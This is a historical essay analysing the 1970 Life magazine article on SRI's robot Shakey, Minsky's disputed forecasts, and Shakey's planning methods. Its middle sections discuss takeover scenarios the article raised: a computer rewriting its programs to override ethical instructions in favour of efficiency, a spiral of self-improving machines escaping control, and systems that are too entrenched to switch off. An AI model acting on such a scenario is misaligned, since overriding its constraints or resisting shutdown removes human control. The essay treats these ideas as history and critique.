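# The 1970 Life Magazine Profile of the Robot Shakey and the Remark That Machines Might Keep Humans as Pets

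## What was the Life article, and who were the people in it?

The American picture weekly Life published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* on 20 November 1970. Its subject was Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey carried a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and a computer in a nearby room controlled it by radio. An operator typed a command, such as an order to push a block off a platform, and programs on the computer worked out the steps. Darrach described one such errand, then turned to the prospect of machines that would think as well as people and that people might fail to control. Most of what he reported on that subject came from Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Writers on artificial intelligence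 still repeat two statements he attributed to Minsky: a forecast that a machine as intelligent as an average person was three to eight years away, and a remark that computers, once in control, might keep people as pets.

### The magazine and the writer

The article ran in volume 69, number 21, starting on page 58B. The contents page lists it as "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", which is why it goes by two slightly different titles. Life spelled the robot's name "Shaky", but the SRI team spelled it "Shakey". Nilsson (2010), a member of that team who later wrote a history of the field, explains that the vehicle shook when it stopped abruptly. Life was a general-interest magazine. The issue had coeducational dormitories on its cover, and the robot article came after an essay on the death of Charles de Gaulle and coverage of a three-week climb of El Capitan.

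Korn Ferry's *The End of Life* puts the magazine's weekly circulation at 8.5 million at its peak in the late 1960s, with perhaps 40 million readers because copies were shared. According to the encyclopedia article *Life magazine*, the publisher, Time Inc., did not announce a cut in circulation from 8.5 million to 7 million until January 1971, so the Shakey issue probably had a circulation close to 8.5 million.

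The magazine was in trouble all the same. Andrew Heiskell, who headed Time Inc., recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that he and his colleagues spent 1970 and 1971 working through possible solutions but found none that lasted. The Harvard Crimson's *Life Magazine Bites the Dust* (1972) reported losses of about $30 million over four years and a final issue on 29 December 1972. There is no evidence that these troubles explain the article's excitable tone, and Life had printed alarming stories about computers well before then.

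Brad Darrach (1921–1997) was a film critic and a writer of celebrity profiles. He joined Time Inc. in 1945 after working briefly at the Providence Journal and the Baltimore Sun, and by 1955 he was the main film reviewer at TIME. The magazine's letter to readers that year ranked him among its best stylists and phrasemakers. His 1956 cover story on Marilyn Monroe drew on a ten-hour interview. He also profiled Marlon Brando, Frank Sinatra and Elizabeth Taylor.

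The writer's years of interviewing film stars give little reason to doubt his article about a robot. He knew how to get people talking and how to take down what they told him, and nothing in his career suggests that he made quotations up. He also had some familiarity with science, since he later worked on the script of *The Search for Solutions*, a 1979 documentary about scientists.

His habits as a profile writer still show in the article. He built it from scenes and characters, with Minsky as a smiling Prometheus and the lesser engineers as men who never look up from their circuits. In 1963 he told TIME that he looked for meaning behind appearance and so would "sometimes do an injustice to a film". He was talking about reviews, but the admission may also be relevant to the Shakey article. He was also careless with small facts. He called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald", and he gave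 Minsky's age as 42 when Minsky had turned 43 in August (though 42 may have been right on the day they spoke). These slips are a reason to check his technical claims. They are only weak evidence against his quotations, which depend on whether he heard and copied the words correctly.

### Artificial intelligence research in 1970

Artificial intelligence was then a small branch of computer science, about fifteen years old. In a funding request, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) defined it as the study of perceptual and intellectual processes using computers. They wrote that its ultimate goal was to understand those processes well enough to make a computer perceive, understand and act in ways that only humans then could.

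The daily work was more modest. Researchers took one narrow ability, wrote a program for it and looked for where it failed. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) describes a typical project, in which a computer with a television camera and a mechanical arm located blocks on a table and stacked them into a tower without step-by-step instructions. Other groups' programs played checkers or chess, proved theorems, or worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Shakey was unusual because it combined several of these abilities in one machine that moved around.

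MIT, Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Stanford University and SRI did much of this work. Their main funder was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, Skinner (2012) argues that ARPA's decisive contribution was to give researchers wide freedom and, after 1961, a sudden large increase in money.

McCarthy and colleagues asked ARPA for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months from January 1970, or about $110,000 a month for one university's project. SRI first proposed its robot to the Defense Department in April 1964 and, after two years of redrafting and visits to the Pentagon, won a contract that started on 17 March 1966. Nilsson calls the contract rather large for its day. At MIT, Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development* (1973) credits ARPA with part of the laboratory's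 support. Darrach was therefore right on the main point when he wrote that people in the Pentagon were paying most of the bill. Some money came from elsewhere, including the National Institute of Mental Health, which supported the Stanford psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby, whose simulated neurotic patient also appears in the article.

### The people in the article

Darrach quotes Minsky in nine passages and no other named person in more than one. Minsky was an obvious person to ask. He and John McCarthy, who led the Stanford project, had laid down the basic concepts of the field, and in 1969 Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Darrach places him at Project MAC, the large MIT computing project that housed his group. That affiliation was going out of date. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, he directed the Project MAC group from 1968 to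 1970 and a separate Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1970. A reporter for the trade magazine Electronics (1967) noticed that Minsky generally avoided the word "robot" because of its science-fiction overtones and preferred "visually controlled manipulator".

Seymour Papert ran the MIT group with Marvin Minsky, and the *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) appeared under both their names. They had also written *Perceptrons*, a book that showed mathematically what an early kind of learning machine could and could not do. They had just begun trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to convey that when Mary had a little lamb she did not have it for lunch.

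Three men led the Shakey project. Charles Rosen, who headed SRI's research on neural networks (systems that learn to recognize patterns from examples), proposed a mobile "automaton" in a memo of November 1963. Nils Nilsson came to SRI in 1961 from the Air Force, where he had worked on the statistics of radar signals. He helped design Shakey's methods for finding its way and planning its actions, and descendants of those methods are still in use, according to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*. Bertram Raphael joined in April 1965 because the group needed someone trained in artificial intelligence. Darrach names all three and reports their opinion that the robot could do far more than he saw, but he quotes none of them by name. The SRI scientists he quotes, including the one who talks of being "hunted by an intelligent machine", are unnamed.

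The article also features Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon, who with Allen Newell had written some of the first programs that solved problems by reasoning. Simon told Darrach he worried about what mass leisure might do to people. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, worked with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum on DENDRAL, a program that used chemists' rules of thumb to work out the structure of organic molecules. Lederberg was interested in getting computers to write their own programs. Ross Quillian, whom Darrach introduces as an expert on computer memory, had devised a way to store the meanings of words as a web of linked concepts. The article ends with him telling Darrach that if people and machines ever came into conflict, his loyalties would go to "intelligent life", whatever it was made of.

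These people knew one another well. Raphael had written his doctoral thesis at MIT under Minsky. Minsky had advised Rosen and Nilsson on their robot before it was built, and spent two weeks at SRI in August 1964. Two younger members of the Shakey team, Richard Fikes and Stephen Coles, had earned their doctorates under Newell and Simon. Darrach says in passing that he checked Minsky's predictions with other people in the field and found broad agreement that such a machine would come. He may well have done so, but if he asked at these laboratories, he was asking Minsky's colleagues, former students and friends, most of them funded by the same agency. Their agreement is good evidence of what the field believed in 1970, but weaker evidence that the belief was sound.

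### Earlier press coverage

Life had written about thinking machines before. In the spring of 1961 it ran a long feature by Warren R. Young, "The Machines Are Taking Over", with a subtitle warning that computers might soon outthink man. Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* quotes Young as writing that the American economy was close to "the point of no return" in its reliance on computers. Time Inc.'s business magazine, Fortune, followed in October 1964 with Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*

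Life's October 1967 special feature on computers, which Graham-Cumming (2026) excerpts in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*, was skeptical that a machine could learn and think as a brain does. Its writers estimated that equipment with a twentieth of the brain's capacity would fill several barns, and nobody had a wiring diagram of the brain to copy. A veteran programmer told them that after three years of constant instruction such a machine might still be unable to reason, and might say that 2 and 2 make 5. Three years later, Life told its readers that Shakey's "brain" proved that machines can think. No discovery between 1967 and 1970 explains the reversal, but the later article had a different writer, a working robot to describe and Minsky to interpret it.

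Shakey was already somewhat famous by then. The New York Times had covered it together with robot projects at MIT and Stanford. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* dates that story to 10 April 1968, while other accounts date it to 10 April 1969, and Stanford News places Shakey's press attention in 1969 and 1970. National Geographic printed a picture of Shakey in November 1970, the same month as the Life article, to illustrate a piece on the uses and future of computers. Darrach's article has received far more lasting attention than any of this coverage.

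### The two quotations

Early in the article, Darrach reports Minsky as saying "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and play office politics. It would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. Many of the researchers Darrach consulted thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and a common reply was to ask for fifteen years. Darrach does not quote McCarthy, whose group had told ARPA seventeen months earlier that a full solution was "unpredictably far off".

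The pets remark comes near the end of the article, after a discussion of what might happen if computers ran the economy or the nuclear defenses. Minsky is supposed to have said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only if the machines let them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Life's editors set the line in large type as a heading.

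According to later accounts, Minsky said that Life had misquoted him. If he was right, one of the best-known failed predictions in the history of computing is misattributed, and perhaps so is one of the earliest popular warnings about artificial intelligence. If Darrach quoted him accurately, Minsky both misjudged the date badly and warned about control, and it is unclear how far his error should count against his warning. Darrach began his case for taking the prediction and the warning seriously with a robot in a corridor at SRI, looking for a block.

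## What did the article say about machines outgrowing human control?

Darrach concluded from the errand with the block that Shakey's computer "demonstrates that machines can think". He supported this with two stock definitions of thinking, as exercising judgment and as reflecting in order to reach a conclusion. He added that the machine already thought better than people in recall and mathematical agility, but ordinary computers had beaten people at both for years, so this did little to distinguish Shakey. He used the comparison to reject the "soothing conventional view" that a computer is a glorified abacus, then turned directly to Minsky's forecast.

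After that, it matters who is making each claim. Darrach puts some claims in quotation marks and reports others, without quotation, as the opinion of Minsky or of "the men at Project MAC". Many are his own, including several of the most alarming.

### The forecast and its sequel

The article attributes the forecast to Minsky as a direct quotation, though he is reported to have disputed saying this. The quotation describes a machine with general intelligence as one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Computers at the time were not good at any of these. Greasing a car takes hands and some sense of where things are under the hood, while office politics and jokes take a grasp of what other people know and want. If the quotation is accurate, Minsky was predicting a human-level machine rather than just a better chess player.

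The same quotation continues with the machine reaching genius level and then "incalculable" powers within months. The machine would "educate itself with fantastic speed", but Minsky gives no reason for the speed. An average person with access to a library does not become a genius in a few months, so something about the machine, perhaps its memory or the fact that it never sleeps, would have to make the difference.

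The best evidence against the timetable comes from Darrach himself. Later in the article he writes that no computer program could yet "browse through a book" or watch television and grow as it went, as a self-educating machine would have to do. Shakey understood about 100 words of written English. Computers in general could not converse on a broad range of subjects and had trouble telling spoken words from noise. That fall, Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on learning, starting with nursery rhymes. That project would take up two of the three years in the shortest forecast.

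Darrach says he smiled at his own "instant credulity", as if a clever piece of science fiction had taken him in, and then asked other researchers about the prediction. He quotes the reply "Give us 15 years" without naming a speaker and paraphrases the rest, including the claim that "all agreed" the machine would come and could set off a third industrial revolution, wipe out war and poverty, and compress centuries of growth in science, education and the arts. Further on, however, he mentions "other computer experts" who seriously doubted that circuitry would ever match the "finer psychic processes" of the human mind. These statements are hard to reconcile, and he does not explain them. Perhaps the doubters were not among the people he asked about the forecast, or perhaps he thought a machine could tell jokes and play office politics without the finer processes.

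A 1972 poll offers a rough check on those conversations. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, describes a questionnaire that Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, distributed to 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie asked them when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", which is close to the wording in Life. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all respondents expected this to take at least twenty years, and their answers split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Fifteen years was optimistic by comparison, and three to eight was far outside ordinary opinion. The sample differed from Darrach's, and little is known about how Michie chose it, but the poll makes it unlikely that "give us 15 years" was a cautious estimate for the field.

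The same poll gives the article more support on the question of danger. AI Impacts reports that, among those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial and a few chose "overwhelming". Darrach's claim that "a number of computer scientists" feared the godsend might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that gets out of hand, is therefore fairly well supported. His only supporting quotation is again from Minsky: "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities."

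### Programs that write programs

The article then spends several pages on Shakey, whose abilities Darrach overstated, and on other programs, arranged by how close they come to human thinking. He starts with logic and analogy, then turns to what he calls "soft thinking", the practical kind that makes the best of a bad situation or makes a shrewd guess when time is short. He credits Newell and Simon with showing how computers could do this. Their method had a computer look through broad categories before searching in detail, and then accept a good solution instead of searching endlessly for a perfect one. An MIT professor used this type of programming to imitate a banker who picked stocks for a trust account. The program chose the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases, and the banker said the program's other four choices would have suited him just as well.

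The article turns next to emotion. The psychologist John Loehlin, at the University of Texas, had written a program called Aldous with three emotions. Love made it signal approach, fear withdrawal and anger attack. At Stanford, Colby's simulated patient had so many possible reactions that Colby "can never be exactly sure" what it would decide to do. Any program with enough branches will sometimes surprise its author, even if it has no aims of its own, so this uncertainty falls well short of the step toward independence that Darrach seems to see in it.

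The most advanced stage the article describes is "the autonomous computer", a machine that writes its own programs. Darrach's evidence comes from Lederberg, whose quoted words are about saving labor. Lederberg found it tedious to program a computer afresh for every problem in chemistry, and wondered whether he and Feigenbaum could teach the machine how they did it "and then let it program itself". Darrach adds, in paraphrase, that some initial success had convinced Lederberg that computers could do this in any field, and that in the reasonably near future they would write programs that write programs that write programs. The comparison with a human being who "dreams up projects and carries them out" is Darrach's own.

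Lederberg had some grounds for his confidence. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported that DENDRAL by then outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. The program used a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks, along with other evidence to list the substructures that the answer had to contain and those that it could not. This ruled out a great many conceivable molecules. But DENDRAL was expert in only one subject, and it depended on a stored theory of chemical stability. Repeating its success in "any field" would have required a comparable theory of each field, or a machine that could find one for itself.

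Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a stronger case for machines outgrowing their makers, but Darrach mentions it only as a forerunner of Shakey. Michie noted that the program had learned to play far better than Samuel did, and that this helped to discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". He put its level at that of a good county player, whereas Darrach wrote that it could beat all but a few of the best players in the world. Even by Michie's lower estimate, the program had surpassed Samuel, though only at checkers.

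Darrach moves from self-programming to independence by quoting Peter Ossorio, whom he introduces as a philosopher at the University of Colorado. Ossorio calls free will a characteristic of "serial processors", meaning systems that do one thing after another and have more options than they can use. On his account, such systems have to choose, and both people and computers are serial processors. This definition is far too broad. A payroll computer of 1970 also worked through its tasks one at a time and selected among alternatives, and nobody worried about losing control of it. Later in the article, "autonomous" describes a machine that can throw off human instructions. Nothing Ossorio says shows that computers have, or will get, independence in that sense.

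The article presents most of the dissent at this point, but only briefly. Darrach reports that many computer scientists thought people who talked about computer autonomy were "indulging in a lot of cybernetic hoopla". He quotes none of these scientists and gives none of their reasons, explaining only that most were engineers who worked on hardware and were preoccupied with the mechanical operation of their machines. Their jobs don't settle whether they were right, and an engineer who knew how a 1970 computer worked might have had good grounds for doubting that it was on the way to independence. The article gives a slightly better hearing to the experts who doubted that machines would match the finer parts of the mind, perhaps because they accepted that machines might become autonomous and expected the social effects to be immense.

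### Handing over decisions

Minsky is hopeful about the social effects. "The machine dehumanized man, but it could rehumanize him," he says, and Darrach explains that computers could take over routine work and tedious low-grade thinking, leaving billions of people free to do much as they pleased. Simon objects that the Puritan work ethic might "crumble too fast" and that masses of people would succumb to "the diseases of leisure". His worry applies even if computers do just what people want. According to AI Impacts, most of the researchers in the 1972 poll were more hopeful and expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

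Darrach then turns to "an even greater danger", people's growing dependence on computers. He himself says that this dependence is already irreversible, and that telephone and power grids, airlines, the mail, food distribution and the big government bureaucracies would all face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers. His predictions come from unnamed experts, who expected economic planners to delegate "nearly complete control" of the national and even the global economy to computers. They also expected diplomats to defer to computers that simulated the whole Soviet state, and thought the Defense Department might have to give up human direction of military policy for efficiency, lower costs and faster reactions.

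Darrach describes two kinds of dependence on computers. An airline that cannot sell tickets when its computer fails depends on the computer as it depends on electricity, but people still decide where the planes fly. Letting a computer set economic policy gives it the decisions as well. Darrach moves from the first kind to the second with the words "what's more", as if the second were only a larger amount of the first. The passage would be stronger if he had shown that the first tends to produce the second, though the pressures he mentions suggest how it might. In his account, each institution hands over a few more decisions because the machine is quicker or cheaper, without anyone seizing power or setting out to surrender it. This could happen with computers well short of human level.

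Other researchers discussed similar fears in June 1972, when Michie and nine others, including McCarthy, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to consider the social implications of their work. Powell found in the records that the risks they listed included a loss of freedom as decisions passed from people to machines, and "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". They also feared cut-throat international competition. All of these fears have counterparts in the Life article. This shows that they were not a journalist's invention, though it doesn't prove that Minsky spoke the sentences attributed to him.

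Darrach asks what guarantee there is that machines making such decisions will always consider people's best interests. In his paraphrase, Minsky answers that there is none unless we provide it, and that providing it will be hard because people cannot guarantee that their own decisions serve their interests. Darrach then imagines a safeguard in which programmers instruct a supercomputer to test every important decision for its value to human beings. But he adds that an autonomous computer could "presumably" write another program that countermanded the "ethical" instructions. The computer would not have to be malicious, since this would be "merely a matter of computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

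The argument depends heavily on the word "presumably". A machine that can rewrite its instructions can remove the ethical test, but it would need some other aim that made removal worthwhile, and at this stage Darrach offers only creativity. A few paragraphs later he suggests a motive that makes the argument more coherent, when he imagines a computer that rates "its own efficiency above its ethical obligation". A computer told to run an economy efficiently might come to treat the ethical test as an obstacle and get around it without hating anyone. The idea that a machine could be dangerous without ill will is one of the more careful points in the article.

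It is also uncertain whether the sentence about malice is Minsky's or Darrach's. In the body text it has no quotation marks and no "says Minsky". Yet Life set its opening words, "There need be no question of computer malice", in large type as a heading with a closing quotation mark. The only other heading with that mark is the pets remark, which is a quotation in the body. Another heading, "Computers will be playing office politics", turns an example from Minsky's forecast into a statement with no date. Minsky may have said the words about malice, and Darrach may have worked them into his own prose. It is just as possible that whoever wrote the headings took the sentence from a paragraph full of Minsky's opinions and assumed it was his. It is therefore unsafe to quote the line as Minsky's, and the mismatch is a small sign that Life did not strictly separate speech from commentary.

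### The spiral and the plug

The article attributes the next danger to "the men at Project MAC" as a group. They reason that once computers can program one another, one of them will "in fairly short order" be able to design and build a successor far more capable than itself. That successor could then do the same, "and so on indefinitely". The only direct quotation from Minsky here is his comment on this prospect, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

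Here each machine makes its successor, whereas in the forecast a single machine educates itself. The reasoning depends on two assumptions that neither Darrach nor the group he is paraphrasing argues for. The first is that machines that write programs will go on to design and build hardware, which takes factories, materials and experiments as well as cleverness. The second is that each improvement will be no harder to make than the last. If improvements get harder, the process could slow down or stop while people were still able to follow what was happening.

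Darrach writes in his own voice that people can monitor computers and make "an occasional check" on what they are doing, but that this was already difficult with the larger ones and future machines might be far too complex to keep track of. The Serbelloni group shared this worry and, according to Powell, proposed more research into programs that could understand other programs. Such programs might well help, but people would then be relying on one computer's analysis of another.

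Darrach then asks why people couldn't just unplug the machine. He quotes Minsky as saying that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its whole economy "is like cutting off its food supply". Minsky adds that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that with the American system off "they would have us at their mercy".

This is arguably the best argument in the article because it doesn't require the computer to be a genius, conceal anything or resist. Once a country depends on it heavily enough, people will leave a faulty system running because stopping it would do more immediate harm. However, Minsky shows only that stopping it would be very harmful, not that it would be impossible. A country that had kept its older methods in working order would suffer less, and one that believed its defense computer was about to destroy it would presumably accept almost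 any other loss to stop it. The point about the Russians holds only while the faulty system still protects the country. Nobody in the article mentions that a rival three years behind would soon face the same problem and so might have its own reasons to agree on limits.

The concerns about delegating to computers and the difficulty of unplugging them do not depend on the forecast. A computer of modest intelligence could run an economy badly and still be too disruptive to turn off. The spiral does require a machine that can design a better one, but not by 1978. An error about the date therefore weakens the case for concern about control less than later retellings might suggest by placing the two quotations close together.

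### The pets remark in its place

Just before the pets remark, Darrach reports a condition that people seldom repeat with it. In his paraphrase, Minsky and Papert believed that the problem of computer control "will have to be solved" before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. This reads as a requirement rather than a prediction. Darrach then adds, in his own words, that a computer directing the economy or the nuclear defenses could destroy the social order, "or destroy man", if it valued efficiency over its ethical obligation.

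The article quotes Minsky only after this. "Once the computers got control," he says, "we might never get it back", and people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, or with luck as their pets. In context, he is describing what could happen if people failed to solve the problem first. He gives no date and does not connect the remark with the forecast of three to eight years near the start of the article. The heading in large type repeats the remark about luck and pets but leaves out the condition that computers had already got control, so a reader turning the pages would see a general prediction about the human future.

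Much of the remark follows from what comes before it. If people depend on the machines too much to switch them off, and the machines no longer obey, then people survive at their sufferance. The loss of control could plausibly be permanent for the same reasons, and Minsky says only that it "might" be. But to keep people as pets, a machine would need some fondness for them, curiosity about them, or at least a use for them, and nothing earlier in the article gives it any of these. The computer that overrides its ethical instructions for the sake of efficiency has no evident reason to keep pets, which may be why Minsky says people would be lucky if it did.

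### Meat, the Pentagon and Quillian

Even without a catastrophe, "the people at Project MAC" expected a machine more intelligent than man to severely shock people's sense of their own worth. Darrach asks whether the human brain is outmoded and whether evolution in circuitry has replaced evolution in protoplasm. Minsky replies, "And why not?", and adds that the brain is "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Darrach then notices that Minsky is smiling.

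Minsky evidently liked the idea that the brain is a computer, since the IEEE Computer Society lists a shorter version, "The brain happens to be a meat machine," among his sayings. The remark comes late in the article and sounds like a provocation, but it is the logical starting point for his forecast. If the brain is a computer, then some computer can do what a brain does, and the forecast becomes a question of when. Someone who rejects this premise has little reason to accept Minsky's timetable. But the premise doesn't establish the date or whether people would lose control of such a machine.

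Darrach states his opinion of the researchers most plainly here. He calls men like Minsky admirable, even heroic, and thinks he can see in their eyes that what they have done haunts them. The "lesser figures" bent over their circuits depress him, and they seem to recall the skeptical engineers he dismissed earlier. The article quotes Minsky as saying that he has warned people at the Pentagon "again and again" about entering "very dangerous country", and that "they don't seem to understand".

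No one in the article, including Minsky, proposes stopping or slowing the research. The men at Serbelloni took much the same position. Powell shows that they were willing to name dangers but put off acting on them until the technology advanced, and McCarthy held that it was "too early to speculate". She considers this disingenuous and traces it partly to fears for their funding. Her evidence concerns a different group, and Minsky was not at the meeting. His repeated warnings to the Pentagon, if he gave them, went further than anything the Serbelloni group agreed to do.

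Darrach was worried by what he had heard at Project MAC and went to Quillian for reassurance. He describes Quillian as a nice warm guy with a house full of dogs and children, and one of the best-balanced men in the field. Quillian first said he hoped that people and "these ultimate machines" could collaborate without conflict. If they could not, he said, "we may be forced to choose sides", and his loyalties would go to intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". The article presents all of these remarks as direct quotation. Until then it had treated control as a contest between people and machines with all humans on the same side, but Quillian was saying he might side with the machines.

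## What could Shakey do, and how far did the article overstate it?

Darrach's main evidence for taking talk of runaway machines seriously was an errand he said he had watched Shakey perform at SRI. He was right about the central event, in which Shakey pushed a ramp up to a platform, rolled up the ramp and pushed a block off. Photographs of it survive. But much of the rest of his account conflicts with the SRI team's own reports, which also explain how the robot came to use a ramp.

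### The vehicle and its computers

Shakey was a motorized cart with a driven wheel on each side and a movable head on top, which held a camera and a range finder that measured distance by reflected light. According to the project reports that SRI reprinted in 1984, the head's pivot was a little over four feet above the floor. Seven "cat whiskers" and a push bar detected bumps. The cart stopped if the bar lost contact with the object it was pushing, and it would not move while a whisker was touching something, but a programmer could override both automatic responses. One radio link carried commands and instrument readings. Another carried the television picture to the computer, which reduced it to a grid of 120 by 120 or 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of gray.

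The team simplified the surroundings to suit this equipment. The objects were boxes and wedges with plain surfaces painted red, gray or white. The team first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light back to the range finder. Overhead fluorescent lamps and pale walls and floors nearly eliminated shadows, and the floor tiles had no markings the camera could detect. The only marking the team deliberately added was a dark molding along the bottom of the walls, so the scientist who told Darrach that Shakey "guides himself by watching the baseboards" had some basis for it. The cart could travel only on nearly flat surfaces. Vision was hard even in these conditions, and the researchers described their first step toward a general ability to see as "very small indeed". Carnegie Mellon's *SRI's Shakey* likewise says the robot located large blocks, "alas unreliably".

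Shakey ran on two computers in succession. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) describes a first complete system, finished late in 1969, and a second from 1971. The first used an SDS 940 with 64,000 words of memory at 24 bits each, or about 1.5 million bits, which Raphael called "just barely large enough for the simplest problems". The second used a PDP-10 with 192K words of 36 bits, or 7,077,888 bits, a little under one megabyte. Darrach gave the capacity of Shakey's brain as "more than 7 million" bits, which is correct for the PDP-10 but nearly five times too high for the SDS 940.

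The cart was slow. SRI's programmers let other computing continue while it moved because, they wrote, "the robot moves very slowly". No measured top speed has come to light, nor has a timing of the ramp task from the typed command to the fall of the block.

### How the robot planned

The 1969 system planned by proving theorems with QA3, a program that used a method Cordell Green devised at SRI. A person typed a command in a limited form of English, and another program translated it into formal logic. QA3 then tried to prove that a situation existed in which the command had been fulfilled. If it found a proof, it could extract a plan from the proof.

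Raphael explained this to his audience with a window. The robot is at position A in an initial situation, S0, and an open window, W, is at position B. The programmer states these facts as axioms and adds some general rules. One is that the robot will be at whatever position it goes to. Another is that if the robot is beside an open window and performs the action "shut", the window will then be closed. Asked to prove that W is closed in some situation, the program arrives at this:

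Closed(W, shut(W, go(A, B, S0)))

The expression is a plan when read from the inside outward: start in S0, go from A to B, then shut W.

The proof also needs the axiom that an open window stays open while the robot moves, which a person would never think to mention. Without it, the program cannot prove that the window is still open when the robot reaches B, so it cannot apply the rule about shutting it. A robot that can do many things in a world with many objects needs a great many such axioms about what each action leaves unchanged. This is one form of the "frame problem", which Raphael called a perennial bookkeeping problem. He said it eventually led SRI to give up the method as a general way of solving robot problems.

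Its replacement was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. STRIPS represents the present state of the world as a set of statements and each possible action as an operator with three parts. The precondition must be provable from the current state before the robot can use the operator. The delete list names the statements that the action makes untrue or unreliable, and the add list names those it makes true. The state after the action is therefore:

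new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

Any statement not on the delete list carries over unchanged, so nobody has to write that moving about leaves windows open.

*Research and Applications*, a report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues on the year from October 1970, lists the operators in use. The preconditions for the operator for going through a door are that the robot is next to the door, that it is in one of the two rooms the door joins, and that nothing blocks the door on either side. The operator's delete list removes the facts about the robot's old coordinates, its old room and whatever it was next to. Its add list records that the robot is in the other room, next to the door. The operator doesn't specify how to steer, which separate hand-written routines handled.

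To build a plan, STRIPS compared the goal with the current state, picked an operator that would reduce the difference, and treated that operator's unmet preconditions as new goals. This style of search came from the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and his colleagues. STRIPS still used theorem proving, but only to work out what followed from the facts in any one state and whether an operator applied there.

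The same report describes a task for the new system. A person types an instruction to block a certain door with a certain box, and STRIPS finds a five-step plan: go to one door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place. The robot's model of its surroundings contained 170 statements about seven rooms, their doors and three boxes. Raphael and colleagues considered this quite large compared with the models earlier problem solvers had used. By the coordinates in the model, all seven rooms would fit inside a rectangle of about 37 by 48 feet.

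Two further additions, both absent from the 1969 system, mattered for the claims in Life. STRIPS could replace the particular rooms and boxes in a finished plan with variables and store the result, so a plan for getting from room A to room B became a plan for getting between any two adjoining rooms. An executive program called PLANEX checked after each step whether the step had worked and whether the next one was still needed.

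Photographs date the ramp task to October 1969, so the theorem prover, QA3, must have planned it. The date of Darrach's visit to SRI is unknown, but it was presumably in 1970, when STRIPS was still in development. If he saw Shakey carry out a plan of its own, QA3 had most likely produced it.

### The ramp task, step by step

The online history *Shakey* reproduces four photographs of the task, dated 7 October 1969. The command in the caption, to push the box off the platform, is almost word for word what Darrach saw the scientist type.

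The table below reconstructs the task in STRIPS form, which is easier to follow than a proof. SRI used the first operator, for pushing an object next to another object in the same room. The other two are invented for this example, because SRI's 1971 list covers boxes, rooms and doors but has no operator for climbing a ramp. The table omits facts that stay true throughout, such as that everything is in one room and that the ramp is pushable.

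| Action | Must be true first | Deleted | Added | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | | | Robot on floor; block on platform; ramp across the room |
| Push ramp to platform | Robot, ramp and platform in the same room | Ramp across the room | Ramp next to platform; robot next to ramp | Robot on floor; block on platform; ramp next to platform; robot next to ramp |
| Climb ramp | Robot on floor and next to ramp; ramp next to platform | Robot on floor; robot next to ramp | Robot on platform | Robot on platform; block on platform; ramp next to platform |
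| Push block off | Robot and block on platform | Block on platform | Block on floor | Robot on platform; block on floor; ramp next to platform |

A planner of this kind works backward from the goal, which here is a block on the floor. The only operator that achieves this requires the robot to be on the platform, and the only operator that puts the robot there requires the ramp to be next to the platform. The robot can push the ramp there from its own starting position, so the search ends. In the notation of the 1969 theorem prover, the plan would look something like pushoff(block, climb(ramp, push(ramp, platform, S0))).

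Darrach looked at the platform, thought that Shakey's wheels were too small, and got gooseflesh when he realized that Shakey was "thinking the same thing I am thinking!" Shakey's planning program didn't need to consider the size of the robot's wheels. The programmers had described one way of getting onto a platform, which was to use a ramp. The program worked out the order of the steps itself, which was a real achievement in 1969, but it relied on the programmers' description of what ramps do.

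### What Darrach could have seen

Darrach's account of the errand is hard to reconcile with either version of the robot. In the 1969 system, as Raphael described it, a "trivial program" turned the finished plan directly into a series of movements, with no opportunity to check progress. The slightest error could make the whole attempt fail, and a long plan had virtually no chance of success. Darrach's Shakey sets off down a corridor, looks for the platform in one room after another, stops to consider the problem when it finds the platform, notices that only one corner of the ramp is touching, and nudges the ramp until the gap closes. A robot that planned every movement in advance and then carried out the plan without checking its progress could not have done this by itself.

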